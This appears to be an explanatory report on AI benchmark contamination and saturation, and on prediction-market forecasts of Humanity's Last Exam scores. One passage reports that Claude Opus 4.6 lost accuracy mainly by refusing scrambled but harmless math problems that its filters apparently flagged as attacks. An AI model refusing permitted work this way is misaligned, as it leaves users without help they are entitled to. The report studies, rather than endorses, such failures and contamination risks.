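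The complaint spread in January 2025 through *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied there that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. He also said that Epoch AI should have made openness with contributors a condition of the deal. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes him as saying that Epoch AI should have pushed harder for transparency from the start.

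Besiroglu also pointed to a holdout set that OpenAI couldn't see. But *bruce's shortform*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, highlighted a statement by Epoch AI's Elliot Glazer that this set didn't exist yet. In its formal reply, Epoch AI said it was still finalising 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. It also acknowledged that the agreement had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

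The critics had a good case about disclosure. But the verbal agreement doesn't show whether OpenAI gained an unfair advantage. Outsiders can't check that the company kept it, and a company could benefit without training on the problems, for instance by using them to choose between versions of a model.

Epoch AI has since compared OpenAI's models on problems whose solutions the company has and on problems whose solutions it lacks. The results come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*:

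| Model | Problems | OpenAI has the solutions | OpenAI lacks the solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (best of two runs) | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the 20 problems that OpenAI couldn't see. Epoch AI reasonably concluded from GPT-5.2 Pro's result that there was no evidence of overfitting, but those 20 problems may be easier, which would hide an advantage on the others. On Tiers 1 to 3, scores were higher on the problems that OpenAI could see. The margin of error on that gap is about 15 points, so it is compatible with no advantage or with a large one.

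A better check would be to run other companies' models on the same two sets. If one set is easier, those models should also score higher on it, whereas access to solutions should help only OpenAI's models.

### What happens when testers change the questions?

The early experiments made models look fragile. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) summarises several of them, including GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 study that generated new versions of grade-school arithmetic problems. Accuracy fell by up to 65% when a problem included one extra clause that seemed relevant but wasn't. In another 2024 study, GSM1k, researchers wrote new problems in the style of a popular arithmetic test. According to Opoku and Banahene, some model families scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, while others showed almost no gap.

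Leading models from 2026 are much harder to throw off. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, altered the text of the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests in 13 ways. They reversed the order of the words, mixed two problems together, or wrote the text back and forth across a grid like a snake. Where a model needed a rule to decode the text, the prompt supplied it. The mathematics and the answers stayed the same. Averaged over the 13 changes, accuracy fell by:

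| Model | Average drop |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| Nemotron-7B | 53% |

Claude's drop came mainly from refusals. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attack. Qwen and Nemotron, which are smaller open models, had trouble with the altered text itself, especially when the alteration split words into separate letters. Even Gemini's score depended on the snake's direction. On the 2024 contest, it scored 99% when the snake ran horizontally and 65% when it ran vertically.

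These results show that GPT-5.4 doesn't depend on the usual layout of a problem, but they don't rule out that it had seen the problems before. A model that decodes the text and recognises the question can still answer from memory.

To measure how serious this weakness is, Opoku and Banahene deliberately trained four models on the public wording of 100 arithmetic questions. Compared with questions that hadn't leaked, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on reworded versions that the models had never seen. An auditor who compared the two wordings would have noticed only the six-point difference and missed about three quarters of the effect.

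They also audited five open models on 200 arithmetic and 200 school science questions, and found no clear advantage on the public wording. In four of the ten comparisons, they could rule out an advantage of more than about five points. But if rewording misses three quarters of the effect, a measured advantage of five points could mean a total advantage of about 20. A rewording experiment that finds no advantage is therefore weak evidence that a model is free of contamination.

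A newly written exam is a better check, because nobody can have memorised it in advance. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) used the AIME mathematics contest held in February 2025. The researchers predicted each model's score from its score on an older mathematics test, then checked whether models released after the contest beat their predictions by more than earlier ones did. Across 90 models, the later ones exceeded their predicted scores by slightly more, but a difference of that size would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The researchers don't rule out modest contamination. GPT-6 Astra's high score on TheoPhysEval's unpublished physics problems, even without web search, is stronger evidence that leading models can handle new questions.

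Models handle changes to a question's wording better than changes to its meaning. Contestants in the AIMO Interpretability Challenge try to predict which problems a model will still get right after the problems are altered. One alteration adds a statement that contradicts the rest of the problem, so the right response is that no solution exists. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid et al., 2026) reports that this was the deciding change in 43% of cases across eight systems, while surface changes such as rewording mattered in 10% or fewer. The estimate is based on only seven olympiad problems.

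In one test, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, an open model, gave 274 answers to contradictory problems and never detected a contradiction. In 44% of them, it gave the answer to the problem as it was before it was altered. Memorisation could explain this, but so could a tendency to treat every exam question as having an answer. Qwen3.5-4B detected contradictions slightly less often in problems that were familiar to it. This hints at memorisation, though the length of the problems explains part of the pattern. Both models are very small, so the leading models may handle such problems better.

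### Do private and expert-written tests last longer?

If leaks were the main reason for rising scores, private tests should stay useful for longer than public ones. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues looked for this pattern in 60 text-only tests in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, first released in February 2026. They call a test saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest level that any model seems able to reach.

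Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, with the standard error of that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and index = exp(−R²).

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Twenty-nine of the 60 tests had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers count as high saturation. The index tended to be higher for older tests and was lower for tests with more questions.

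Private tests were no less saturated than public ones, but the sample contained only four private tests, so this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help. Tests written or selected by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. Akhtar and colleagues are also cautious about this result, because the groups differed in age overall. They name ARC-AGI as a test that had held up, but ARC-AGI-2 now barely separates the best models.

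The index also makes tests look more saturated than they are. To stop very large tests from dominating, it replaces the number of questions with its square root when it calculates the standard error, so HLE's 2,500 questions count as 50. On Phan and colleagues' current leaderboard, the best score is 54.8% and the fifth-best is 44.5%, which gives HLE an index of 0.34, or "moderate" saturation. With all 2,500 questions counted, the gap between those two scores is more than seven standard errors, so HLE still separates the leading models easily.

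### Is HLE a test of knowledge or of reasoning?

A high score reflects both knowledge and reasoning ability. The instructions for question writers in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* allowed questions on very specific topics, including historical details, trivia and local customs. A question about a local custom tests knowledge because the custom can't be deduced. Patel and colleagues argue that gains on HLE and GPQA therefore reflect a mix of wider knowledge and greater ability.

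Their own test is meant to require only simple knowledge. In one problem, a historian has a letter dated October 1955 and asks which building hosted the meeting it describes. The letterhead includes a ZIP code, and the United States introduced those in 1963, so the letter is probably a fake. Most American adults could follow that reasoning once someone pointed it out. The hard part is noticing the discrepancy instead of answering the question as asked.

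Knowledge and reasoning don't always improve at the same rate. *Prescriptive Scaling* estimates the best scores that models with 13 billion parameters, a small size by current standards, can reach on different tests. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the estimate rose from 3% to 94% on hard mathematics problems, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that relies more on knowledge than the mathematics problems do. Small models can apparently learn to solve mathematics problems but have less room to store facts, so a large model may beat a small one on HLE without being better at reasoning.

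On the other hand, scores on different tests tend to rise together. The same researchers found that three underlying factors accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores across the tests they analysed, and only one rose clearly with the computing used in training. The leading models' gains on HLE are therefore unlikely to come from memorising HLE alone. But the shared factor may not be reasoning, because larger models also know more about almost everything.

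Stronger evidence comes from Patel and colleagues, who tested Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, with and without its thinking mode. With thinking off, the model's estimated ability fell by about a third of the range between the weakest and strongest entries on their leaderboard. The model had the same stored facts both times, so a difference in knowledge can't explain the drop. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.5 scored much higher on contest problems when it could write out its steps.

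Recall and reasoning are also hard to separate in real research. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a FrontierMath problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. Finding a forgotten result and seeing that it applies is a useful research skill, but the author meant to test a different one.

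GPT-5.4 Pro's results also illustrate the warning in Humanity's Last Exam that a high exam score isn't proof of research ability. In early 2026 it solved half of the problems in FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 but none of Epoch AI's open problems. But by October, AI agents had solved several important open problems in mathematics, including Navier–Stokes. The agents can't have remembered those proofs, because nobody had written them. Some AI systems can therefore reason well enough to do original research, although agents can work far longer than a model taking an exam and can use tools to check their steps.

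## How does a market price become a forecast of a test score?

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens. One contract on Kalshi, an American exchange, pays $1 if a model scores at least 65% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) by the end of 2026, and nothing otherwise. In mid-August 2026 it cost about 37 cents, which suggests traders as a group thought the event was roughly 37% likely.

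Someone who thinks the chance is 50% expects the contract to be worth 50 cents, so they have reason to buy it at 37 cents. Someone who thinks the chance is 20% could pay 63 cents for the opposite side, which pays $1 if no model gets there, and expect it to be worth 80 cents. Their purchases push the price in opposite directions, and it settles where the two sides roughly balance.

That balance need not be the traders' average opinion. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) reviews the theory. In a model by the economist Charles Manski, traders ignore risk and stake all their money. A price of p is then consistent with an average belief between p² and 2p − p², so a price of 37 cents could reflect an average belief between 14% and 60%. In later models, traders stake their money more cautiously, and the price equals the average belief if opinions are spread symmetrically. The later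 models seem more realistic, since few people would stake all their money on a test score.

### Four places to find a forecast

Traders set the prices on Kalshi and Polymarket by betting real money. On Polymarket, a new contract gets its first price when an offer for "yes" and an offer for "no" add up to a dollar. For example, one person might offer 60 cents for "yes" and another 40 cents for "no", and whoever is right collects the dollar. Other offers wait in an order book until someone accepts them. The highest waiting offer to buy is the bid, and the lowest offer to sell is the ask. If the bid is 34 cents and the ask is 40, Polymarket displays the midpoint, 37%, though a buyer would pay 40 cents. When the gap is wider than 10 cents, it displays the price of the last trade instead.

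Manifold is a market too, but its users trade with play money.

Metaculus users submit probabilities instead of trading, and the site combines them into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. If five equally recent forecasts are 40%, 55%, 60%, 62% and 90%, the median is 60%, and it would still be 60% if the person who entered 90% had entered 99%. On a market, that person could have moved the price by betting heavily. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* describes a score for each forecaster that takes the place of profits and is designed to reward people for reporting what they believe.

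### From a ladder to a distribution

A threshold ladder is a set of contracts on the same score at rising levels. In mid-August, Kalshi's HLE contracts for the end of 2026 stood near 97 cents for at least 50%, 89 cents for at least 55% and 37 cents for at least 65%. Subtracting each price from the one below it on the ladder gives the chance that the score lands between the two levels:

| Highest score by the end of 2026 | Calculation | Implied chance |
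|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 100 − 97 | 3% |
| 50% to 55% | 97 − 89 | 8% |
| 55% to 65% | 89 − 37 | 52% |
| 65% or more | 37 | 37% |

The median is the score that the result is equally likely to fall above or below. It lies somewhere between 55% and 65%, because the price passes 50 cents there. Linear interpolation assumes that the 52% is spread evenly over that band, so the median is

55 + 10 × (89 − 50) / (89 − 37) = 62.5%.

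These prices are consistent with traders putting most of the probability just above 55%, in which case the true median would be lower.

Anthropic had reported 57.8% for Claude Fable 5 in June, but the 55% contract was still priced at 89 cents in August. The traders weren't necessarily wrong, because the contracts settle on the figure shown on a Center for AI Safety page. The price is a forecast of that figure, which can differ from what the best model can do.

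A fuller ladder shows how rough the method can be. Octagon's *Highest score on Humanity's Last Exam before Dec 31, 2026?* (2026) lists nine Kalshi contracts as they stood on May 21. The last column is calculated from the midpoints between bid and ask:

| Score at least | Bid and ask | Last trade | Money traded | Chance of stopping before the next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83¢, 84¢ | 87¢ | $350 | 21% |
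| 55% | 62¢, 63¢ | 63¢ | $9 | 7% |
| 60% | 55¢, 56¢ | 56¢ | $17 | 16% |
| 65% | 39¢, 40¢ | 39¢ | $8 | 9% |
| 70% | 30¢, 31¢ | None | $0 | 11% |
| 75% | 19¢, 20¢ | 21¢ | $166 | 5% |
| 80% | 14¢, 15¢ | 11¢ | $350 | 8% |
| 85% | 6¢, 7¢ | 6¢ | $620 | 0% |
| 90% | 6¢, 7¢ | 7¢ | $751 | 6.5% |

The remaining 16.5% is the chance of a score below 50%. The median is 61.7%, almost the same as in August, but the May distribution is much wider.

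The distribution is also implausibly jagged. It makes a score of 50% to 55% three times as likely as one of 55% to 60%, and it rules out a score between 85% and 90% but not one above 90%. There is no reason to expect either pattern. The last trades are worse, because they make a model more likely to reach 90% than 85%, though any model that reaches 90% has also reached 85%. Octagon shows the 70% contract at 0%, apparently because nobody had traded it.

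Traders can profit from a real contradiction of this kind by buying the lower level and betting against the higher one. At the actual quotes in May, though, that pair would have cost 101 cents for a guaranteed payout of $1, so the contradiction existed only in old trades.

### When the price tells a reader little

By August the contract for a score of at least 85% had a bid of 4 cents and an ask of 48. These quotes fit almost any probability from 4% to 48%, because a trader who thinks the chance is 10% won't buy at 48 cents or sell at 4, and neither will a trader who thinks it is 40%. The midpoint of 26 cents is therefore not a 26% forecast. The contract for at least 65% narrows the range a little, since it stood at 37 cents and the higher score can't be likelier than the lower one.

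A narrow gap between bids and asks doesn't guarantee a good price either. In May the gap was only a cent, but people had traded just $2,271 on the whole ladder and less than $10 on the 55% contract, so one person trading a few dollars could have set that contract's last price. Other HLE contracts have drawn more interest. The data site Struct lists 203 traders and $66,000 for a Polymarket contract on whether an OpenAI GPT model would reach a stated score by the end of June 2026.

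Fees let small errors survive. In the period that Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi charged people who accepted a waiting offer

0.07 × C × P × (1 − P)

dollars, rounded up to the next cent, for C contracts at a price of P dollars. A hundred contracts at 37 cents would cost $1.64 in fees, so a trader who thought they were worth 38 cents each would have no reason to buy. At 97 cents the fee is only 21 cents per hundred. Kalshi's *Fees* adds that some markets have different rates, and that some also charge the person whose offer was waiting. InGame (2026), which compared American platforms in late August, found Polymarket the cheapest regulated exchange for most trade sizes.

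Buyers also have to wait for their money. If they could earn 3.5% a year elsewhere, a guaranteed dollar at the end of December was worth about 98.7 cents in mid-August, so even a contract certain to pay out might trade a little below $1. A dollar guaranteed in ten years would be worth 71 cents today, which is a serious problem for long-range forecasts. Kalshi reduces this problem by paying 3.5% on cash and open positions to eligible American users with an average balance of at least $250.

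Larger contradictions between prices can last when traders use play money. In May 2025, the price in Manifold's *Humanity's Last Exam score in 2025?* implied a 55% chance of a score above 50% by the end of that year. That same week, Manifold's *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam* covered nearly the same question in ten-point bands, and the chances for the bands above 50% added up to 37%. With real money, someone could have bought "no" in the first market for 45 cents and the bands above 50% in the second for 37 cents, paying 82 cents to receive a dollar as long as both markets settled the same way.

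The expected score that Manifold displays for a ladder can also be wrong. By December 2025, it was −16% for the first of those markets. Only the contracts for scores above 50%, 75% and 90% were still open, and the formula probably failed once the lower ones had settled.

### Forecasting the date instead of the score

Contracts can also use the same score with different deadlines. If a contract on a model reaching 85% by the end of 2026 costs 30 cents and one for the end of 2027 costs 55 cents, the prices imply a 25% chance that a model first reaches 85% during 2027.

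Manifold's *Before what year will AI achieve 85% or higher score* had a separate answer for each period. In April 2025 its traders gave AI a 26% chance of reaching 85% on HLE before 2026, 27% during 2026, 16% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 8% in 2029 and 8% in the five years after that. The total was therefore 26% by the end of 2025 and 53% by the end of 2026. If the 27% is spread evenly over 2026, the median date was late November of that year.

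Only 12 people had traded in the market. The probabilities for the periods add up to 100%, which leaves no chance that models would reach 85% after the last period, or never reach it because of errors in the answer key.

### How can anyone tell whether a forecast was good?

A single forecast of 37% can't be proved right or wrong, since the event either happens or doesn't. People can measure the accuracy of many forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between each forecast probability and its outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

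Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance to one event, which happens, and a 60% chance to another, which doesn't. The squared errors are 0.1² = 0.01 and 0.6² = 0.36, and the forecaster's score is their average, 0.185. Lower scores are better. Saying 50% both times would have scored 0.25, and being certain and wrong both times would have scored 1.

Squaring may look like a needless complication. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers a simpler rule, under which forecasters score whatever probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. The trouble is that this rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and reports r expects a score of

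0.7r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.4r,

which is highest at r = 1, so the best strategy is to claim certainty. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is 0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r², which is lowest at r = 0.7. A rule under which honesty is the best strategy is called proper.

A forecaster needs more than good calibration, which means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. If five of ten events happen, a forecaster who gave each one a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. A forecaster who gave five of them an 80% chance, of which four happened, and the other five a 20% chance, of which one happened, is also perfectly calibrated but scores a better 0.16, because those forecasts separated likely events from unlikely ones.

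### One ladder is one test

A single test score settles every contract on a ladder, so the contracts shouldn't be counted as separate forecasts. If the final HLE score is 62%, the contracts for 50% and 55% pay and the one for 65% doesn't, and the August prices would have a Brier score of 0.050. If the final score is 54%, only the 50% contract pays, and the same prices would have a Brier score of 0.310.

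Adding easy contracts to the ladder also improves the result. Four more contracts on scores of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, all priced close to $1, would lower the 0.050 to 0.021. A fair test of a forecasting method needs many separate questions, and even separate forecasting questions about HLE aren't fully independent, because one strong new model can settle several of them.

The same problem affects research on whole markets. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, studied 588 million Polymarket trades and calculated what buyers of contracts under 10 cents would have earned by holding them to the end. The average return was a loss of 6.3% when every contract was weighted equally, but a gain of 4.1% when contracts were grouped by event and every event was weighted equally. Events with many contracts tended to give worse returns, and they dominated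 the first figure.

### Are market prices accurate?

Prices on large exchanges help predict outcomes. Bürgi and colleagues examined 46,282 Kalshi contracts, up to April 2025, and found that higher-priced contracts won more often and that prices became more accurate as closing neared. Hoffman (2026), in *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy*, reports a Brier score of 0.02 just before closing and about 0.09 three months earlier. Those figures come from Kalshi's own researchers, who have an interest in showing that its prices are accurate.

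These Brier scores are also less impressive than they look. If 100 of 1,000 events happen, a forecaster who gives each event a 10% chance scores 0.09 without any idea which 100 it will be. If only 20 happen and the forecaster gives each a 2% chance, the score is 0.02. About two thirds of the prices that Bürgi and colleagues collected were at most 10 cents or at least 90, so it was probably much easier to score well on many Kalshi questions than on a contract priced near 50 cents.

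The best-known error in betting prices is the favourite–longshot bias, in which unlikely outcomes cost too much and likely ones too little. Bürgi and colleagues found that people who bought Kalshi contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit. A small error in probability can cause a large percentage loss. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, its buyers lose 40% of their money on average. Bürgi and colleagues can reproduce the pattern by assuming that traders disagree moderately and slightly overrate small chances. The bias was weaker in the 2025 data.

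The bias is less certain on Polymarket. Counting every dollar spent equally, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe estimate a loss of 19.3 cents per dollar on contracts priced under 10 cents, but the margin of error includes zero. They found a clear bias in politics and cryptocurrency markets and none in sport. In technology markets, the result depended on how they weighted the purchases.

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured how far prices on both exchanges should be moved to match the outcomes. Le fitted this equation to prices between 5 and 95 cents:

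logit(q) = a + b × logit(p), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

Here p is the price and q is how often the event happens. If a is zero and b is greater than 1, prices are too close to 50%. On Kalshi, b averaged 0.99 in the last hour before closing and 1.32 when closing was more than a month away, so early prices tended to be too close to 50%. The effect was strongest in politics, where a price of 70 cents a week before closing corresponded to a chance of about 83%.

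With b = 1.32 and a = 0, the August HLE prices of 89 and 37 cents become 94% and 33%. The median moves only from 62.5% to 62.2%, because the correction pushes the two prices in opposite directions. The correction matters more to someone who cares about a single contract. But it is uncertain whether Le's average applies to AI tests, which weren't one of the six subjects in the Kalshi data. Even among those subjects, b ranged from 0.96 for entertainment to 1.74 for sport at that distance.

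Thin markets are a bigger reason for caution. Bürgi and colleagues looked only at the last ten days before closing, and they dropped contracts with less than $1,000 of trading or a final gap of more than 20 cents between bid and ask. None of the nine HLE contracts had reached $1,000 of trading by May 21, and the 85% contract in August would also have failed the bid-ask rule if its gap had lasted until closing. The good general record of market prices is therefore weak evidence for the accuracy of an HLE price several months ahead.

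Insider trading could make these markets unusually accurate. A company knows its model's score before the public does, and Hoffman points out that nothing corrects a price faster than a trader who already knows the answer. But Kalshi's rules for the HLE contracts prohibit people with such information from trading.

### Trend lines, surveys and tournaments

A forecaster can do without traders and extend a line through past scores. The top score on Scale AI's HLE leaderboard rose from 8.0% in January 2025 to 46.4% at the start of May 2026. A straight line through those two points reaches about 66% by the end of the year. But a straight line eventually passes 100%, so forecasters often prefer an S-shaped curve,

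s(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where L is the highest possible score, k sets the speed and t₀ is the date when the score reaches half of L. With L at 100%, the curve through the same two points reaches about 74%. With L at 85%, to allow for errors in the answer key, it reaches about 69%.

The choice of curve alone changes the forecast by eight points. All three figures are above the 61.7% median from Kalshi's ladder that May. The traders may have expected progress to slow, or new models to take a while to appear on the page that settles the contracts. A trend line can't account for such things unless someone adjusts it, and it gives no probabilities until the forecaster adds a margin of error based on how far off similar lines have been.

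In a survey, researchers ask specialists for their estimates, usually once. They can include questions that nobody would trade on, and they can ask for reasons. But respondents normally gain nothing by being right, the answers go out of date when a new model appears, and the people who reply may be more excited or more worried about AI than those who don't.

In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions and are scored on their accuracy, so organisers can give more weight to forecasters with good records. Le notes that teams in one such tournament, the Good Judgment Project, were well calibrated, and that moving a group's average forecast further from 50% can improve it when the group is underconfident. Surveys and tournaments have a mixed record of forecasting AI test results.

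The public site Good Judgment Open also asks a crowd for probabilities, but without trading. Its question *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) opened in February, when the Center for AI Safety listed a top HLE score of 38.3%. A day after it opened, the crowd gave a 34% chance of a score between 50% and 55%, a 45% chance of 55% to 65%, and a 21% chance of 65% to 75%. Interpolation gives a median of 58.6%, not far below Kalshi's later figures. But the crowd gave no chance to a score below 50% or above 75%, which is far too confident ten months ahead. The crowd may have been only a handful of people so soon after the question opened.

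## How did forecasts of Humanity's Last Exam scores turn out?

Forecasts for 2025 were too high. At year's end, Gemini 3 Pro had the best score on Scale AI's official leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), 37.5%, while crowds of forecasters had expected between 47% and 65%. Forecasts for 2026 look closer, but the year isn't over, and several outcomes depend on which source's scores are used.

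### The makers' own forecast

In the early-2025 version of their paper, Phan and colleagues wrote that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of that year. Live Science dates the prediction to the exam's launch, when OpenAI's o1 had the highest score, at just over 8%.

Dan Hendrycks, who led the project, had earlier created MMLU, a similar exam. Fortune (2025) reported that the leading models had mostly mastered it by late 2024. Hendrycks said the idea for a harder exam came from a conversation with Elon Musk, who had dismissed MMLU's questions as undergraduate level.

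*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the version that *Nature* accepted on November 25, 2025, omits the prediction. Five weeks then remained before the predicted date, and the best official score was more than 12 points below the predicted level. The paper keeps the general argument that models have gone from near-zero to near-perfect scores on other tests in a short time, but gives no date.

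Nobody can score the original prediction exactly, because "plausible" isn't a probability. If the test's makers meant 20%, their squared error was 0.04, which is good, but if they meant 60%, it was 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by forecasting 50%. Either way, the prediction was somewhat early. Anthropic reported a no-tools score above 50% in April 2026, but the top score on the official leaderboard was still 46.4% on May 1, so by that measure the prediction was at least four months early.

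### What the crowds expected

The table compares forecasts of the best score in 2025. The central estimates for Manifold's score bands come from the midpoint of each band.

| Forecast | When | Central estimate | Chance of a score above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 14 forecasters | 2025 | 64.6% | Just over 75% |
| Metaculus, 24 forecasters | 2025 | 55.4% | — |
| Manifold, thresholds | May | 53.8% | 55% |
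| Manifold, score bands | May | 47% | 37% |
| Manifold, score bands | August | 54% | 57% |
| Manifold, thresholds | Early December | — | 11% |
| **Official result** | December 31 | **37.5%** | **No** |

The worst forecast came from the 14 people who answered a Metaculus (2025) question about the year's top score on the full exam. The middle half of their combined forecast ran from 50.6% to 75.1%. The result fell below that range, which should happen a quarter of the time even when forecasts are well calibrated, but the median was 27 points too high. When the question had 24 forecasters, the estimate was about nine points lower but still far above the result.

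A trend line would have produced much the same error. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) shows a best score of 18.8% on April 10, up from o1's 8.8% at the launch in late January. A straight line through those two scores reaches about 53% at the end of December, close to the 53.8% that Manifold displayed in May.

That line was too steep partly because the test makers' filtering had lowered o1's score but not that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 18.8%. Progress then slowed. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which used the leaderboard from late June, notes that all reported scores were still below 30%. The best official score was 25.3% in August and didn't jump to 37.5% until November.

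Manifold's traders became more optimistic during that slow summer. In the market with score bands, they raised the probability of a result above 50% from 37% in May to 57% in August, and lowered the probability of 30% to 40%, the band that contained the official result, from 22% to 13%. The squared error of their forecast on whether the result would exceed 50% rose from 0.14 to 0.32.

The most likely reason is a run of impressive model launches. On July 9, xAI reported 44.4% for Grok 4 Heavy, according to There's An AI For That. Google reported 34.8% for Deep Think in August. These announcements were good reason to raise a forecast, but neither score appeared on the leaderboard meant to settle the market.

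### Scoring the May forecast

Manifold's threshold market had five contracts in May 2025, and the official score of 37.5% gives an outcome for each:

| Score above | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.9% | Yes | 0.011² = 0.0001 |
| 25% | 93% | Yes | 0.07² = 0.0049 |
| 50% | 55% | No | 0.55² = 0.3025 |
| 75% | 18% | No | 0.18² = 0.0324 |
| 90% | 6% | No | 0.06² = 0.0036 |

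The squared errors add up to 0.3435, so the Brier score is 0.3435 / 5 = 0.069. The 50% contract accounts for 88% of the total.

The traders' average score of 0.069 is much better than the 0.25 that anyone could get by answering 50% every time, but it overstates how well they forecast. The leaderboard had already shown 18.8% in April, and one trader had asked Manifold to settle the 10% contract. Without that contract, the average rises to 0.086. The other four contracts all depended on a single test score, and the traders expected it to be 16 points higher than it was.

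Manifold's traders had mostly corrected the error by early December, when they gave an 11% chance to a score above 50%. They also gave a 5% chance to a score above 75%, though reaching it would have required the best official score to double in four weeks. Betting against this would have earned a trader about 5% in play money, a small incentive. Some traders may also have worried about how Manifold would interpret the rules.

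### Whose score counts?

The threshold market's rules allowed it to be resolved using the official leaderboard "or other credible sources". On April 10, 2025, the leaderboard's best score was 18.8%, but OpenAI had already reported 26.6% for Deep Research, an agent that browses the web. Whether the contract for a score above 25% should resolve "yes" therefore depended on which source was used.

The contract was still trading at 93% a month later, so traders evidently didn't treat OpenAI's figure as decisive. The top score on the leaderboard passed 25% in August, when GPT-5 scored 25.32%, eight questions above that threshold on an exam of 2,500.

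Using company figures could also have changed which band won in the market with score bands. By the end of 2025, Google had reported 41.0% for Deep Think without tools, which falls in the 40–50% band, while the leaderboard's 37.5% falls in the band below. The written rules favour the lower band because they allow other sources only if the leaderboard is out of date.

Traders in Manifold's score-band market argued about whether models with tools should count. One asked whether models that search the web were eligible. Another thought that an AI is still an AI whatever tools it has, so a third asked about a model that could chat live with human experts. The second trader said that such a model should not count. The reply was that web search also draws on what people know, so the two differ only in degree.

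They also worried that a company could train a model on the public questions and score above 90%. The private questions might expose such a model, but nothing in the rules would have lowered its public score. They decided to trust the leaderboard's owners not to list obvious cases of cheating. The market's creator had planned to judge which models counted, but then realised that they were building a large position in the market. They changed the rules to rely on a consensus of reliable sources or on Manifold's moderators.

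The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI publish separate official scores, which can differ for the same model. In January 2026, the University of Sydney (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro's leading score as 38.3%, and Good Judgment Open found the same figure on the Center's page in February. Scale AI's figure was 37.5%. The Center lists HLE under a "Text Capabilities Index", so it may leave out the questions with images. No contract for 2025 had a threshold between the two scores, but the difference could matter in 2026.

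### Betting on Claude and GPT in 2026

Polymarket offered contracts on the best Claude and GPT scores by June 30, 2026. Its rules were stricter than Manifold's, because only Scale AI's leaderboard counted. These are the Claude prices from Orrery's *The market moved*, Accrue's *Will an Anthropic Claude model score at least 55%* and CryptoSlate's *Claude score on Humanity's Last Exam by June 30?* (2026):

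| Claude score of at least | Mid-May | Early June | June 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 20¢ | 23¢ | 29¢ |
| 50% | — | 8¢ | 20.5¢ |
| 55% | — | 4¢ | 7.2¢ |

These prices looked far too low if judged only by Anthropic's announcements. By mid-May the company had reported scores without tools of 46.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 56.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, so by its own figures Claude had already passed all three levels. But Scale AI had measured Opus 4.7 at 36.2%, and only vetted users could access Mythos Preview. In early June the contract for at least 35% was priced at 100%, and the one for at least 45% at 23%.

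Traders were therefore betting partly on Scale AI's testing schedule. A bet on a new Claude model could pay out only if Scale AI tested the model and published the result before the deadline, however well the model did in Anthropic's own tests.

The June prices fit this explanation. In early June, the price for 50% was about a third of the price for 45% (8 / 23 = 35%), so traders thought a Claude model that reached 45% would probably score below 50%. By June 16 the ratio had risen to 71%. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that month and reported that it scored 57.8% without tools. Traders who had seen that score could reasonably expect the new model to clear 50% easily if it appeared on the leaderboard, but they still gave only a 29% chance of any Claude model reaching 45% in time.

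The 55% contract should have settled as "no". The highest score on Scale AI's leaderboard in early December was 54.8%, so unless the company has removed a higher entry, no Claude model had reached 55% by June. Only one model on the leaderboard is above 50%, so the 50% contracts for Claude and GPT can't both have paid out.

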